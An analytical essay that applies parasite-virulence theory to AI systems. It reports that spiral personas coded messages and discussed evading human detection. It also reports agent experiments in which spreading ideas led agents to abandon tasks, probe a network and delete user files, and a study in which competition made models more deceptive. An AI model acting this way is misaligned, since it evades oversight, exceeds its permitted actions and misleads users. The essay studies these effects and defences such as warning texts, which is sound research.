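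How harmful an AI persona becomes depends both on whether it spreads through an intermediary and on whether a user's decline makes his posts more or less likely to reach and persuade someone else.

### The spiral personas

Lopez began by asking what chatbots were getting their newly psychotic users to do. She searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work. She found almost nothing that fitted the pattern before January 2025, then a few cases, then a sudden rise at the start of April. GPT-4o had started the vast majority of the cases.

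Her post describes a typical case month by month. In April, a user announces that his chatbot has awakened. In May, the two become what they call a "dyad", a human and an AI who post together and sign off jointly, often with a row of symbols. In June, the persona starts a project, such as a new forum, a campaign for AI rights or a long manifesto. By July, the AI is writing nearly everything posted under the user's name, and some pairs hold long conversations with other pairs. In August, many users drift back to their old interests, often after the persona tells them too obvious a lie.

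Two kinds of text help the personas last and spread. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to produce this general type of persona in anyone's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on the newer GPT-5. A "spore" is a fuller record of one specific persona, which lets a user revive it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Most users keep their spores private, but some publish them. In the R0 formula, seeds raise the rate of new infections, while a private spore mainly makes an existing one last longer.

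Many of the manifestos were also meant to get the personas' ideas into the training data of future models. Some texts were in code. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, which writes data as strings of letters and digits that few people can read unaided. Lopez decoded the messages and found that they endorsed non-violence and the preservation of life.

She judged that most of these relationships harmed users, mainly because the persona reinforced their false beliefs, including an inflated sense of their own importance. Full psychosis was uncommon, though, and many cases seemed harmless. The effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. Heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism appeared to make people more susceptible.

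These observations show that a recognisable pattern existed, but not how common or harmful it was. Lopez recorded 115 cases on Reddit and, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), estimated that there were about 10,000 across several sites at one point in 2025. She could find only people who posted in public, and she had very few full transcripts. One person decided which cases fitted the pattern and which users had come to harm, and there was no comparison group of similar people who had never encountered such a persona. The monthly sequence is also more regular than the actual cases, since Lopez says that the timing varied and that she arranged some of it for the sake of the story.

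CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a non-profit group's account and the second attempt to count cases, puts the projects at about 30 per cent of cases. That is a high rate for something that takes so much work, but most of the users CivAI tracked did not start one, so Lopez's impression that the projects are a very consistent development is misleading.

Sources disagree about when the outbreak began, and the timing affects which causes are plausible. SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, an article on a Czech technology site, dates it to shortly after the late April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering. Lopez places the rise several weeks earlier and suspects an update of 27 March. She also considers the memory feature of 10 April, which let ChatGPT refer to past chats. Users credited that feature, but it too came slightly late to explain the first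 surge.

### Four ways for a persona to spread

*Persona Parasitology* matches each way these patterns persist or spread to a biological route of transmission, and uses that route to infer how much harm the pattern can do.

| Route | Counterpart in biology | What the pattern needs from the user | Predicted harm to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting relationship | Direct transmission | Regular conversation for weeks or months | Low, perhaps even a benefit |
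| Evangelism on platforms | Vector transmission | Enough health to keep posting | Higher |
| Training data | Environmental transmission | One upload | Highest |
| Machine to machine | Direct transmission between AIs | Nothing | Unclear, with no selection against it |

The post gives two reasons to expect patterns to specialise. A text that is very good at spreading by one route will probably be worse at the others. Defences also differ by route, so a pattern needs different features to get past a forum's moderators than to get past a filter on training data.

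The first row has a difficulty, because a long relationship keeps a persona going but does not by itself spread the pattern to anyone new. If a user never shares anything, his persona leaves no descendants, however well or badly it treats him, and selection among texts cannot act on it. Selection could still act through the company, if the company noticed that such users kept paying and trained its next model to keep them. The pattern would then spread through product design, where success depends on how long people stay.

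Evangelism fits vector transmission less well than it seems to. Ewald's argument works for malaria because the mosquito carries the parasite, so the sick person doesn't have to travel. A user who posts for his persona is both host and carrier, more like somebody with a cold who spreads it by going out. *Persona Parasitology* notes that a visibly unwell person makes a poor evangelist, but that a dramatic breakdown might attract attention and so help the pattern spread. Both effects are possible, and nobody has measured which is larger. The user's old posts are more like spores in soil, because a forum keeps them available without any further effort from him.

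Training data is the route closest to the Curse of the Pharaoh, and in the evolutionary models, combining it with the other routes should favour harm. A pattern that spreads through conversation and posts gains another way to spread if an exhausted user leaves behind a large archive for the next AI model to learn from. But a training run mixes that archive with text from millions of other people. Even if a harsh variant gets its user to write twice as much as a mild one does, the new AI model may learn a blend of the two, leaving the harsh variant with no distinct line of descent. Companies can also filter the archive out. The route still exists in principle, and the persona doesn't have to intend it, since posts about spiral personas will enter training data by default.

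One piece of evidence suggests that the 2025 outbreak did not depend on models learning the behaviour from posts in their training data. TechRepublic reports that Lopez produced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the phenomenon took off. The model can't have learned the behaviour from posts written in 2025, so it must already have been capable of it.

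For the route in the last row, *Persona Parasitology* argues that selection no longer protects people once they play no part in transmission. As a comparison, it says that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals. But removing the penalty for harm does not make harm an advantage, as the rare paralysis from poliovirus shows. People were also still part of this route in 2025. CivAI describes users who pasted one AI's words into a reply so that another could answer, and quotes one who joked that they had become "copy and paste bots". If a user had become too ill to do this, the conversation would have ended.

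### What happened when GPT-4o went away

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, which gives a rough test of what sustained the personas. If the personas depended mainly on users and their texts, people could have used their seeds and spores to move them to another model, and Lopez found that many did. If the personas came mainly from GPT-4o's own tendencies, new cases should have stopped. Lopez thought GPT-4o was almost the only model that adopted such a persona without prompting.

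The first withdrawal came with the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 and lasted only days. Users protested, and according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep the older model for paying customers and to watch how many of them used it. Lopez noticed a marked decline in the phenomenon from that month. The decline is hard to attribute to such a short withdrawal, although many users suspected that OpenAI had restored a weaker version, and those who did not pay had lost access to the model. The campaign is the closest parallel in this story to a host saving its symbiont, because it showed that users' attachment could keep a model in service.

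OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this second withdrawal lasted. The API, which programmers use to reach OpenAI's models, would not change for the time being. TechRepublic reports that posts about the Spiral then fell sharply, but that about half of the accounts Lopez had first recorded were still active and devoted to the subject, and that newer models could still produce the behaviour under some conditions. SMARTmania reports much the same, but both articles retell a report by The Verge that relied on Lopez, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

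The sharp fall suggests, but does not prove, that GPT-4o itself had been supplying much of the activity. A fashion can fade on its own, and the reports give no figures for similar communities that did not depend on the model. Conversations may also have continued in private as posts fell.

The surviving accounts show that the attachment can last, but not that it spreads. SMARTmania adds that many accounts had drawn almost no response and were in effect writing for one reader. Posts that nobody reads can't spread the pattern, so if most users were like this, its R0 through posting was well below one even at its height, and GPT-4o must have started most of the many cases afresh. This would also explain why, as Lopez records, some users were upset to find what they took to be their own insights in other people's posts. They suspected theft, but the same model had probably told them all the same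 thing.

### The predictions in October 2026

*Persona Parasitology* made four predictions and set late 2026 as the time to check the first. That period has only just begun and nobody has published a systematic survey, so any assessment is provisional.

The first prediction was that distinct strains would appear within about a year. Some would keep up long relationships while others quickly exhausted their users, some would suit Reddit and others Discord, and some would appeal to people with no interest in mysticism. The post said that a uniform phenomenon in late 2026 would count against strong selection, and that personas using several routes at once would count against the whole parasitological view. On the available evidence, the prediction is failing. TechRepublic's description from August 2026 has the same talk of consciousness, AI rights and the Spiral as Lopez's from a year earlier.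 In Lopez's account, a single pair often used several routes at once, writing seeds, keeping spores, running a forum and publishing manifestos for future training data. The author allowed that a small outbreak would pass through too few generations for strains to separate, and the outbreak has shrunk. The lack of distinct strains is therefore compatible with the theory of selection, but the theory has had little to explain so far.

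The second prediction was that features that help a pattern spread would persist, while decorative ones would change. According to the post, personas would converge on seeking continuity, arguing for AI rights, distributing seeds and forming pairs with people, while spirals and alchemical symbols would give way to other styles. This was partly right at most. Personas on many models do share the features expected to persist, but they shared them from the start, so this is weak evidence of convergence. The spiral was also still there in 2026.

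The third prediction was that suppression would produce personas better at escaping notice, perhaps within months. Lopez had already seen coded messages and open discussion of how to avoid human detection. The reports from 2026 do not describe a new generation of camouflaged personas. Companies may not have applied the kind of pressure the prediction requires, since removing a model deprives visible and hidden personas alike of the system they run on. Any count of public posts would also miss well-hidden personas, so the prediction remains unresolved.

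The last prediction was that harm would split into two groups, with many quiet and nearly harmless cases, some dramatic ones, and fewer in between. It cannot be graded because nobody has measured harm across a fair sample of users. People in quiet, contented relationships have little reason to post about them, while breakdowns attract attention, so public cases could look increasingly dramatic even if the average user was doing better.

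In a 2025 reply to Lopez, the commenter nostalgebraist gave what may be a deeper reason for the poor results. To predict how far a text will spread, one has to know why people choose to pass it on, which is a question about their beliefs. Lopez thought users did so because they felt hopeful and special, as early members of something great. With the parasitological view, one can work out what would follow if some texts recruited users better than others, but not which texts would do so.

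### Agents that pass ideas to other agents

Spread between machines is easier to study because researchers can repeat the experiments many times without involving a person. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether an idea could spread among AI agents through ordinary messages. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. They obtained their starting texts by artificial selection, keeping the ones that spread best.

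In the first set of experiments, six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. One of them carried the idea from the start and could only send messages. The other five could write code, message one another and keep a private memory file. Before the end, a notice warned them that they would soon lose everything except that file. A language model then scored each file from 0 to 3 for how far it promoted the idea. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its file scored 3, which required clear advocacy.

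The experiment tested two fairly harmless ideas, the welfare of whales and the welfare of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the supremacy of a single country and the supremacy of AI over people. The harmful ideas spread less well than the harmless ones. AI supremacy took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The harmless ideas spread on nearly all the models. Both kinds spread much less well when the first agent could reach only one colleague, who then had to convince the rest.

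Infection could ruin the agents' work. In one run, agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but could not because they had no email. In another, agents on Gemini 3 Flash abandoned their programming work and wrote files that would preserve the ideology of AI supremacy. In 1 of 20 trials, they ran a command that probed the surrounding computer network. Milder misconduct, such as planning to exclude or "purge" agents that had not converted, was fairly common.

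The second set of experiments tested whether an idea could spread along a long chain of agents that had never met. Two agents talked for ten turns each, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Newly infected agents then met new partners. If an agent infects each partner with probability *p*, the idea keeps spreading when agents meet more than 1/*p* others on average, that is, when R0 is above one.

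The idea's spread depended heavily on where an agent saved it. Each agent had a file describing its identity that it could edit and that it read automatically on waking. Agents that saved the idea there infected 55 per cent of their partners, while those that saved it in another file infected 17 per cent, mostly because they didn't bring it up. With five partners each, agents in the first group would infect 2.75 new agents on average and those in the second 0.85, so the idea would spread in the first group and die out in the second. An infected agent with nowhere to store the idea would presumably stop spreading it once its memory was gone.

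Ideologies often changed as they spread. Over several meetings, a message about the rights of AI systems lost its political content and became a promise to treat the next mind as real. A claim about American dominance became a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on. In such chains, the infection rate held steady while the original content faded. Selection clearly favoured messages that spread, whether or not they kept the content the designers wanted to spread. Texts that agents copied word for word kept their content much better.

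Papadopoulos and colleagues also used chains to spread four actions among agents: planting an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly marking a programmer's files, deleting a user's personal files, and installing software from an unknown source. All four spread on both main test models. More capable models were not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost completely, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team had tuned most of the texts to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the ranking of other models may partly reflect that tuning.

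The strongest protection was a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's identity file. It almost stopped infection, even after the researchers bred new texts to overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to remove the idea from their own files. Giving agents a task also helped, mainly because infected agents became absorbed in it and failed to pass the idea on. Agents trusted messages less when they believed they were on a social network. In a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the researchers could not get an idea to spread through posts alone. When they searched the real Moltbook, they found several attempts but no great success.

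The experiments also help to explain the style of the spiral personas. Many of the evolved texts mentioned resonance, consciousness and survival after memory loss, whatever idea they carried. These themes were mostly about as common in new texts that a language model wrote on request, with no selection, so they came largely from the model. But texts without them spread less well on average, especially the harmful ones, though some spread well without them. *Persona Parasitology* had allowed that the spiral style might be useful, and this result makes the style's survival in 2026 less surprising.

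The most important result for the theory of virulence is that harmful content spread less well. The agents refused harmful ideas because their developers had trained them to, so the protection worked more like an immune system. The trade-off does not explain it, since carrying harmful content did not kill the agents or cut them off from others. *Persona Parasitology* was therefore too pessimistic in supposing that nothing would select against harm once people were out of the chain. Refusal does select against it, but only when the agent detects the harm. Agents agreed to delete a user's files when the text made this look like a useful chore.

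The experiments measure harm to the agents' task fairly directly, since the agents visibly discussed whales instead of writing the program. They provide very little evidence about harm to people. The files and projects belonged to nobody, no user talked to an infected agent, and the researchers chose the harmful content instead of letting it evolve. No agent depended on a person whose decline could have cut short its chances to spread. To learn whether an idea that passes between agents would harm the people they work for, researchers would have to let such agents serve real clients, with safeguards, and compare the clients' money, time and judgement with those of people whose agents had received the warning.

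## Rival AI systems and the host's power to choose

People rarely rely on a single AI system. The bookkeeper might use one assistant for her accounts, another for her letters and a third that came with her bank's app, and all three draw on the same budget and working day. The formulas for R0 and for the two routes of transmission assume one strain per host, so they leave out such rivals. Biologists use the term multiple infection when several strains compete in one host. This competition can make restraint pointless, because another strain can take whatever one strain spares. But a host that can compare several symbionts may also be able to keep the good ones and withhold resources from the bad ones.

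### Sharing a host

Frank (2024), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, treats a shared host as a tragedy of the commons, like a pasture that herders ruin because each of them gains by adding another animal. Let *z*, between 0 and 1, be how hard one symbiont exploits the host, and let *z̄* be the average among all the symbionts inside it. A symbiont that exploits at twice the average level gets twice the average share, so its relative share is *z*/*z̄*. The amount there is to share shrinks as average exploitation rises, and equals 1 − *z̄*. The symbiont's fitness is therefore

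*w* = (*z*/*z̄*)(1 − *z̄*).

Suppose two strains in equal numbers both exploit the host at 0.4, which gives each a fitness of 0.6. If one moves to 0.5, the average becomes 0.45, and the strain that moved gets 0.61 while the other drops to 0.49. If the other then moves to 0.5 as well, both get 0.5, less than they started with. Neither gains by going further, since a strain that moved to 0.6 alone would get only 0.49.

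To find this resting point for any number of strains, Frank uses relatedness, *r*, which here means how far the average *z̄* moves when one symbiont's own *z* moves by one unit. A small increase in *z* raises the symbiont's share, which adds (1 − *z̄*)/*z̄* to its fitness for each unit of increase. It also raises the average by *r*, and each unit of that costs *z*/*z̄*². At the resting point the gain equals the loss and all the symbionts exploit at the same level, *z**, so

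(1 − *z**)/*z** = *r*/*z**,

which gives

*z** = 1 − *r*.

If a host contains *n* unrelated strains in equal numbers, each makes up 1/*n* of the population and moves the average by that much, so *r* = 1/*n*. Exploitation is then 0.5 with two strains and 0.8 with five. *Landscape structure as a driver of eco-evolution in host–parasite systems* measures relatedness as the sum of the squares of the strains' shares. That also gives 1/*n* when the shares are equal, but it gives 0.82 when one strain makes up 90 per cent of the population and another makes up 10 per cent. A rival that small would therefore raise exploitation only to 0.18.

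With a single strain, *r* is 1 and *z** is zero, but the infection can still harm the host. The formula covers only the exploitation that helps a symbiont outcompete its neighbours, and a tapeworm has to take food from its host even when it has no competitors.

Some experiments support the assumption that harsher strains outcompete milder ones inside a shared host. Cressler and colleagues report that in mice infected with several malaria strains, the strain that destroyed the most red blood cells dominated the infection. In water fleas with mixed bacterial infections, the deadliest strains accounted for most of the transmission. Cressler and colleagues also warn that models like Frank's usually ignore how an epidemic changes the number of strains in each host, which can alter the prediction.

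For AI products, relatedness depends on who keeps the money. If one company owns all three of the bookkeeper's assistants, a fee that one forgoes may come back to the company through another, so the three behave like a single strain. If rival companies own them, they are unrelated, even if they all run on the same model. The formula therefore predicts that a customer with five competing suppliers will suffer more from each than a customer with one. Most people expect competition to have the opposite effect, and the formula predicts otherwise because it doesn't include any way for the customer to respond.

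### How long rivals can wait

The basic formula assumes that competition inside hosts and competition between them happen equally often. Frank relaxes this by raising the second factor to a power, so that *w* = (*z*/*z̄*)(1 − *z̄*)^*t*, where *t* is how often groups compete with one another compared with how often their members do. The resting point becomes

*z** = (1 − *r*)/(1 − *r* + *rt*).

With two strains and *t* = 0.1, exploitation rises from 0.5 to 0.91. Phone apps compete for a user's next ten minutes many times a day, but each app loses that user to exhaustion or bankruptcy only once, perhaps years later. Products that depend on attention therefore quite likely have low values of *t*.

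Strains can evolve to exploit a host less when the host has a long future. *Demography and the tragedy of the commons* (Frank 2011) models a colony that grows for several generations before it sends out migrants, and that is more likely to survive if it is larger. Restraint in an early generation therefore continues to benefit the colony in later ones. The ratio of restraint to exploitation changes from *r* : (1 − *r*) to *r*(1 + *G*) : (1 − *r*), where *G* increases with the number of growing generations still to come and with how much survival depends on size. With five strains, exploitation falls from 0.8 when *G* = 0 to 0.44 when *G* = 4. Several AI tools that serve a young firm might show similar restraint, provided that their conduct affects whether the firm survives and that their makers expect to still be serving it when it has grown.

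The model also requires that restraint leave more for the symbionts to share. Frank points out that if the host's yield is fixed whatever the symbionts do, competition tends to increase regardless of relatedness. Money fits the original model fairly well, because a customer whom three suppliers overcharge this year has less to spend next year. Attention fits it less well, because the man with the chatbot has the same number of hours tomorrow evening no matter how badly an app used his time tonight.

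A third party can limit the competition, as a phone's operating system does when it caps the number of notifications. Frank (2011), in *Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion*, calls this policing. If policing suppresses a fraction *a* of the competition, each competitor's tendency to exploit rises to (1 − *r*)/(1 − *a*(1 − *r*)), because the competitors no longer bear the full effects of their exploitation. With two strains and *a* = 0.5, the tendency rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although the harm that reaches the host falls to 0.33. Frank compares such competitors to deep-sea fish, whose internal pressure makes them burst when brought to the surface. If the phone's maker dropped its cap, the apps that had evolved under it would for a while treat users worse than if the cap had never existed.

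### Rivals that weaken each other

Competition inside a host can reduce harm as well as increase it. Some bacteria use their resources to make bacteriocins, poisons that kill competing strains. Cressler and colleagues describe several experiments in which mixed infections of such bacteria killed fewer hosts than single infections did, because the strains spent their resources on fighting each other. Theory predicts that bacteria make the most poison, and so harm the host least, at intermediate relatedness, because a bacterium's poison helps its relatives only when both relatives and competitors are nearby.

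Mixed infections also do less harm when the harm depends on cooperation between microbes. *Pseudomonas* bacteria release molecules called siderophores, which collect iron from the host that any nearby bacterium can use. In a mixed infection, bacteria that make no siderophores, known as cheats, can use the iron collected by those that do. As the cheats multiply, the whole infection grows more slowly and the host is more likely to survive. In another experiment, with viruses that share products inside a cell, cheats spread when many strains competed within each cell, and the virus became milder.

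The nearest equivalent of a bacteriocin in AI is a product that wins customers by finding fault with its rivals. If the bookkeeper's letter-writing assistant pointed out an error in her accounts, she would get a correction and the assistant's maker might gain a sale. She benefits only if the criticism is accurate, but a false accusation could win the same sale. Siderophores are harder to match, because few AI systems that harm people depend on a shared product that a rival could use without contributing to it.

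### Choosing partners and punishing them

A host can escape the tragedy of the commons by letting fewer strains in or keeping them apart. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) argues that selection may favour hosts that do this, since it raises relatedness among the symbionts and brings their interests closer to the host's. A host can also choose among symbionts, either by admitting or keeping the more useful ones (partner choice) or by withdrawing resources from those that do too little (sanctions). In partner fidelity feedback, by contrast, the benefits of helping return to the helper without the host having to tell good symbionts from bad.

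Peas, beans and other legumes do both. They take in soil bacteria called rhizobia, which live in small swellings on the roots called nodules and turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. The plant feeds the bacteria in return. One plant usually has many strains, which it picks up from the soil when young, not from its parents. A strain that supplied no nitrogen could in principle save energy and live on the food the plant gives in return for other strains' nitrogen, so the partnership ought to break down.

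Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, tested whether soybeans prevent this. To compare cheating bacteria with otherwise identical cooperators, they used one normally helpful strain and replaced the air around some of the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen with almost no nitrogen to fix. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's root system, and to single nodules. At all three scales, the bacteria that could not fix nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those that could. The plants appeared to reduce the oxygen supply to the unproductive nodules.

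This is good evidence for sanctions because the bacteria were the same in both conditions, so a difference between strains cannot explain the result. Losing half their offspring is also a heavy penalty for the bacteria, easily enough to outweigh a modest saving in energy. But the experiment compared normal nitrogen fixation with almost none. It does not show that a soybean would penalise a strain that fixed 80 per cent of the normal amount, and most disappointing AI products are closer to that case.

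A legume can punish unproductive bacteria accurately because the bacteria in each root nodule usually descend from a single founder. If the plant starves a nodule that fixes no nitrogen, it harms the bacteria responsible and spares those in neighbouring nodules. A business that buys its AI tools as a bundle, at one price, can't target a single tool this way. It must keep or cancel the whole bundle, so the worst tool can survive because the best one is worth keeping.

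### Slow hosts and fast symbionts

Frean and Abraham (2003), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, found that when a host and its symbiont are in conflict, the one that evolves more slowly can come out ahead, even though the faster one seems to have an overwhelming advantage. Bacteria, for example, go through thousands of generations in the life of one plant. AI products have a similar advantage over people, since a company can change its product every few weeks while its customers may keep the same habits for years.

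In Frean and Abraham's model, a host and a symbiont can each help the other. Suppose that full help lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 4. The host follows a rule that sets how much it gives to a symbiont that does nothing and how much to one that helps fully. If the second amount exceeds the first by more than 0.25, a symbiont gains by helping more, because each extra unit of help lowers its payoff by 1 and brings back more than 4 × 0.25. The rule that achieves this with the least help from the host gives nothing to an idle symbiont and slightly over 0.25 to a fully helpful one. The host then ends up with almost 3.75, and the symbiont with barely more than zero. Frean and Abraham call such a host a miser.

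They then simulated 100 hosts with 25 symbionts each. The symbionts competed inside their host for 25 generations per host generation, and every new host started with random symbionts, so there was no vertical transmission. After about 20 host generations, misers had taken over the host population. Nearly all the symbionts helped as much as they could, and their average payoff was less than a tenth of the hosts'. Evolving quickly hurt the symbionts, because they adapted so fast to whatever rule their host followed that selection among hosts could favor the rule that gave hosts the highest payoff.

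The result depended on each host responding to each symbiont separately. When hosts responded to the average level of help instead, cooperation collapsed on both sides, because a symbiont that helped more gained no more than its neighbours. Frean and Abraham add that the symbionts in the model could not leave. They compare symbionts that can leave to employees who tolerate a mean employer only while the alternatives look worse.

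If people were hosts of this kind, the bookkeeper would not have to understand her assistant or keep up with its updates. She would only need to pay more for good work than for bad, by slightly more than the good work cost to provide. Her slowness would even help, because a fixed rule gives the makers a definite target. However, hosts in the simulation can measure exactly how much help they are getting, so a symbiont can't fake its contribution. Outside the simulation, faking is often the easiest way for a fast-changing product to satisfy a slow-changing customer. The model also replaces hosts that follow bad rules, whereas people with poor judgement remain in the market.

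### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when AI systems compete to be chosen by people who can judge them only by what they write. Two fairly small language models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model played various audience members, comparing competing texts and picking the one it preferred. The researchers trained the writing models on the winning texts and, in one version of the training, also on the audience's reasons. They then measured how well the trained models competed and how often their texts misled or promoted harm.

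| Task | Gain in success | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The increases appeared even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The training rewarded whatever the audience preferred, including some untrue claims, but it did not reward deception as such. This selection by people's choices, or at least by an imitation of them, made the systems worse for the people choosing.

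The percentages compare each trained model with its untrained version, so a large percentage increase may start from a low base. They also do not show that deception caused the extra sales. The audience was artificial and, more important for the theory, never received the product. A buyer who found that a pan was not non-stick could return it, warn a friend and avoid the seller next time, but none of this could happen in the experiment. The study is therefore strong evidence about competition for first impressions but provides little evidence about competition for repeat business.

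Many uses of AI fall between the two. The bookkeeper learns within a day whether her assistant can produce an invoice, but she may not learn whether its tax advice was correct until an inspection three years later. By the logic of sanctions, competition should improve the invoices, but it should favor tax advice that sounds confident, whether or not it is correct.

### Whether users can tell

When harm builds up slowly, a user has to judge the relationship while it is going on. Approval is an unreliable guide because people sometimes give high ratings to conversations that harm them. Hu-Bolz and Stovold have built two mathematical models of how such a relationship might look from inside and outside.

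*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) describes a user who can either investigate the world directly, which takes effort, or ask an AI, which is easier but less reliable. The more the user asks, the less practice he gets at investigating, so investigating becomes harder and he asks more. The paper's simulation reduces this to a user who knows the task well or badly, an AI that is strong or weak, and surroundings that are simple or complex. The simulated user learns by trial and error which prompts work, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

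Hu-Bolz and Stovold used transfer entropy to detect parasitism. It measures how much one party's past helps predict the other's next state, beyond what the other's own past predicts. In one setting, the user strongly influenced the AI, but the AI barely influenced the user. They interpret this as parasitic because the AI gains information and gives little back.

A one-way flow of information is a weak test of harm. A doctor learns far more about a patient's body than the patient learns about medicine, and the patient may still be much better off. A user who shares information also still has it, unlike a host that loses blood or sugar to a parasite. The one-way flow in the model resulted largely from the strengths the researchers chose for each influence, and they acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the model on real users.

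The second model, from Hu-Bolz and Stovold's *Parasitic Masquerade* (2026), divides a whole society into expert users, casual users, cooperative machines and extractive machines. Each group affects the others with a set strength, and only people can observe the world directly. Acting on the world is hard for users who know little and easier for those who know more. In the parasitic version, machines have more influence on casual users, experts have less, and casual users get noisier information.

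The researchers concluded that casual users' apparent learning in the parasitic version was mostly the machines' pull. The users' average knowledge rose from about 0.07 to above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their uncertainty about the world fell further than in the healthy version, from a similar start to 3.10 instead of 3.36 on the model's scale. They worked hard at first, but by about 70 per cent of the way through, their effort had dropped to nothing and they had bunched together at nearly the same few levels of knowledge. When the researchers removed the links between people and machines and ran the model again, the machines' path changed much more than in the healthy version. From this, the researchers concluded that the machines had been drawing heavily on casual users.

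The warning is plausible, and most teachers would recognise a pupil whose essays improve without the pupil learning more. But the model supports it less firmly than the paper's title suggests. In the model's equations, a group's beliefs can become more certain only by moving towards the truth, and less certain only by moving towards ignorance, so a casual user can't become confidently wrong. The lower uncertainty in the parasitic version therefore represents beliefs closer to the truth. Hu-Bolz and Stovold's claim that these users learn only what the machines dictate is an interpretation of what caused the beliefs to change, which the model doesn't measure in the beliefs themselves.

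The paper's other main finding is that healthy and parasitic outcomes can coexist under the same settings. Casual users who began with a lot of knowledge kept it at almost any level of noise. Those who began with little stayed trapped, because acting took too much effort, until the noise passed a critical level. Acting then became easy for enough of them that the whole group jumped to a state of high knowledge and close coupling to the machines. If real societies behave like this, the same assistant could help a profession that learned its trade before adopting it and harm one that adopted it first. A study that averaged the two professions would find very little effect.

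Neither model includes selection on transmission, so no version of the AI gains copies by extracting more or loses them by extracting less. The second model labels one group of machines extractive from the start, and Hu-Bolz and Stovold list whether extraction could emerge by itself as a question for future study. Their work therefore bears on whether hosts could apply sanctions accurately, not on which AI systems would evolve if they did.

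It does suggest a practical test. A company could give the bookkeeper a month's accounts to do without the assistant and compare the result with her work from before she subscribed. If she did better, she had learned something. If she did worse, she might still be right to keep the assistant, but she would know how much she stood to lose if it failed.

### Defences that favour worse parasites

Hosts who cannot judge their symbionts may still be able to protect themselves, but some kinds of protection make the symbionts more harmful. The best-known case is the vaccine against Marek's disease in chickens. In *Imperfect vaccination can enhance the transmission of highly virulent pathogens* (2015), Read, Baigent and colleagues infected both vaccinated and unvaccinated chickens with strains of the virus that ranged from mild to extremely lethal. The most lethal strains killed unvaccinated birds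 so quickly that they shed little virus. Vaccinated birds survived, shed the same strains for weeks, and infected unvaccinated birds in the same pens.

The formula for R0 shows why such a vaccine favours more harmful strains. Suppose that a strain of virulence ν causes hosts to die at the rate *c*ν, where *c* is 1 without a vaccine and lower with one, and that the vaccine does not affect transmission. With the same curve for transmission as in the earlier example, the best virulence for the parasite is

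ν* = √(*h*(μ + γ)/*c*).

Without a vaccine, the optimum was 0.2 a week. A vaccine that prevents three-quarters of the deaths makes *c* equal to 0.25 and doubles the optimum to 0.4. Vaccinated hosts then die of the disease at a rate of 0.1 a week, which is half the original rate but twice what it would be if the parasite had not evolved. Unvaccinated hosts die of it at a rate of 0.4 a week, up from 0.2.

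Experiments with mice also support this prediction. In one described by Cressler and colleagues, researchers passed malaria parasites 18 times through either immunised or unprotected mice. The parasites became more virulent in both groups, as parasites usually do when transferred this way, but significantly more so in the immunised mice. The prediction depends on what a vaccine does, and similar distinctions apply to ways of protecting people from AI.

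| What the defence does | Predicted effect on virulence | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slows the parasite's growth inside the host | Rises | Reminders to take a break that keep a heavy user just well enough to continue |
| Reduces the damage and leaves the parasite alone | Rises | Insurance that pays for an agent's mistakes |
| Blocks infection or onward transmission | No change, or a fall where strains share hosts | Warnings before first use, filters on copied prompts |
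| Neutralises a harmful tool that the parasite still pays to make | Falls, if the defence works well enough | Training and product rules that make flattery useless |

The last row describes the diphtheria vaccine, but whooping cough shows how uncertain such predictions are. Its vaccines also target a toxin, and the disease has returned in rich countries along with more virulent strains. Cressler and colleagues explain that if a vaccine merely reduces the harm a toxin does, the parasite can make more of it at less risk to itself.

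If a vaccine protects only the most vulnerable hosts, most cases will occur among everyone else, and the parasite will adapt to them. Rules that shield children from companion chatbots are worth having for the children's sake, but makers would then tune their products to adults, including lonely ones. The theory doesn't predict that those products would be milder.

Harm can also provoke a defence that ends the infection. Wendling, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Higher phage virulence accelerates the evolution of host resistance*, grew the bacterium *Vibrio alginolyticus* with one of two nearly identical phages for about 240 generations. One phage reduced the bacteria's growth by 73 per cent and the other by 58 per cent. At first, most survivors in both groups carried the phage inside them, which protected them against a second infection but slowed their growth. Mutants that the phage could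 not enter then replaced these carriers. This happened faster with the harsher phage because it slowed its carriers' growth more. Populations exposed to the harsher phage recovered three times as fast, and that phage died out sooner.

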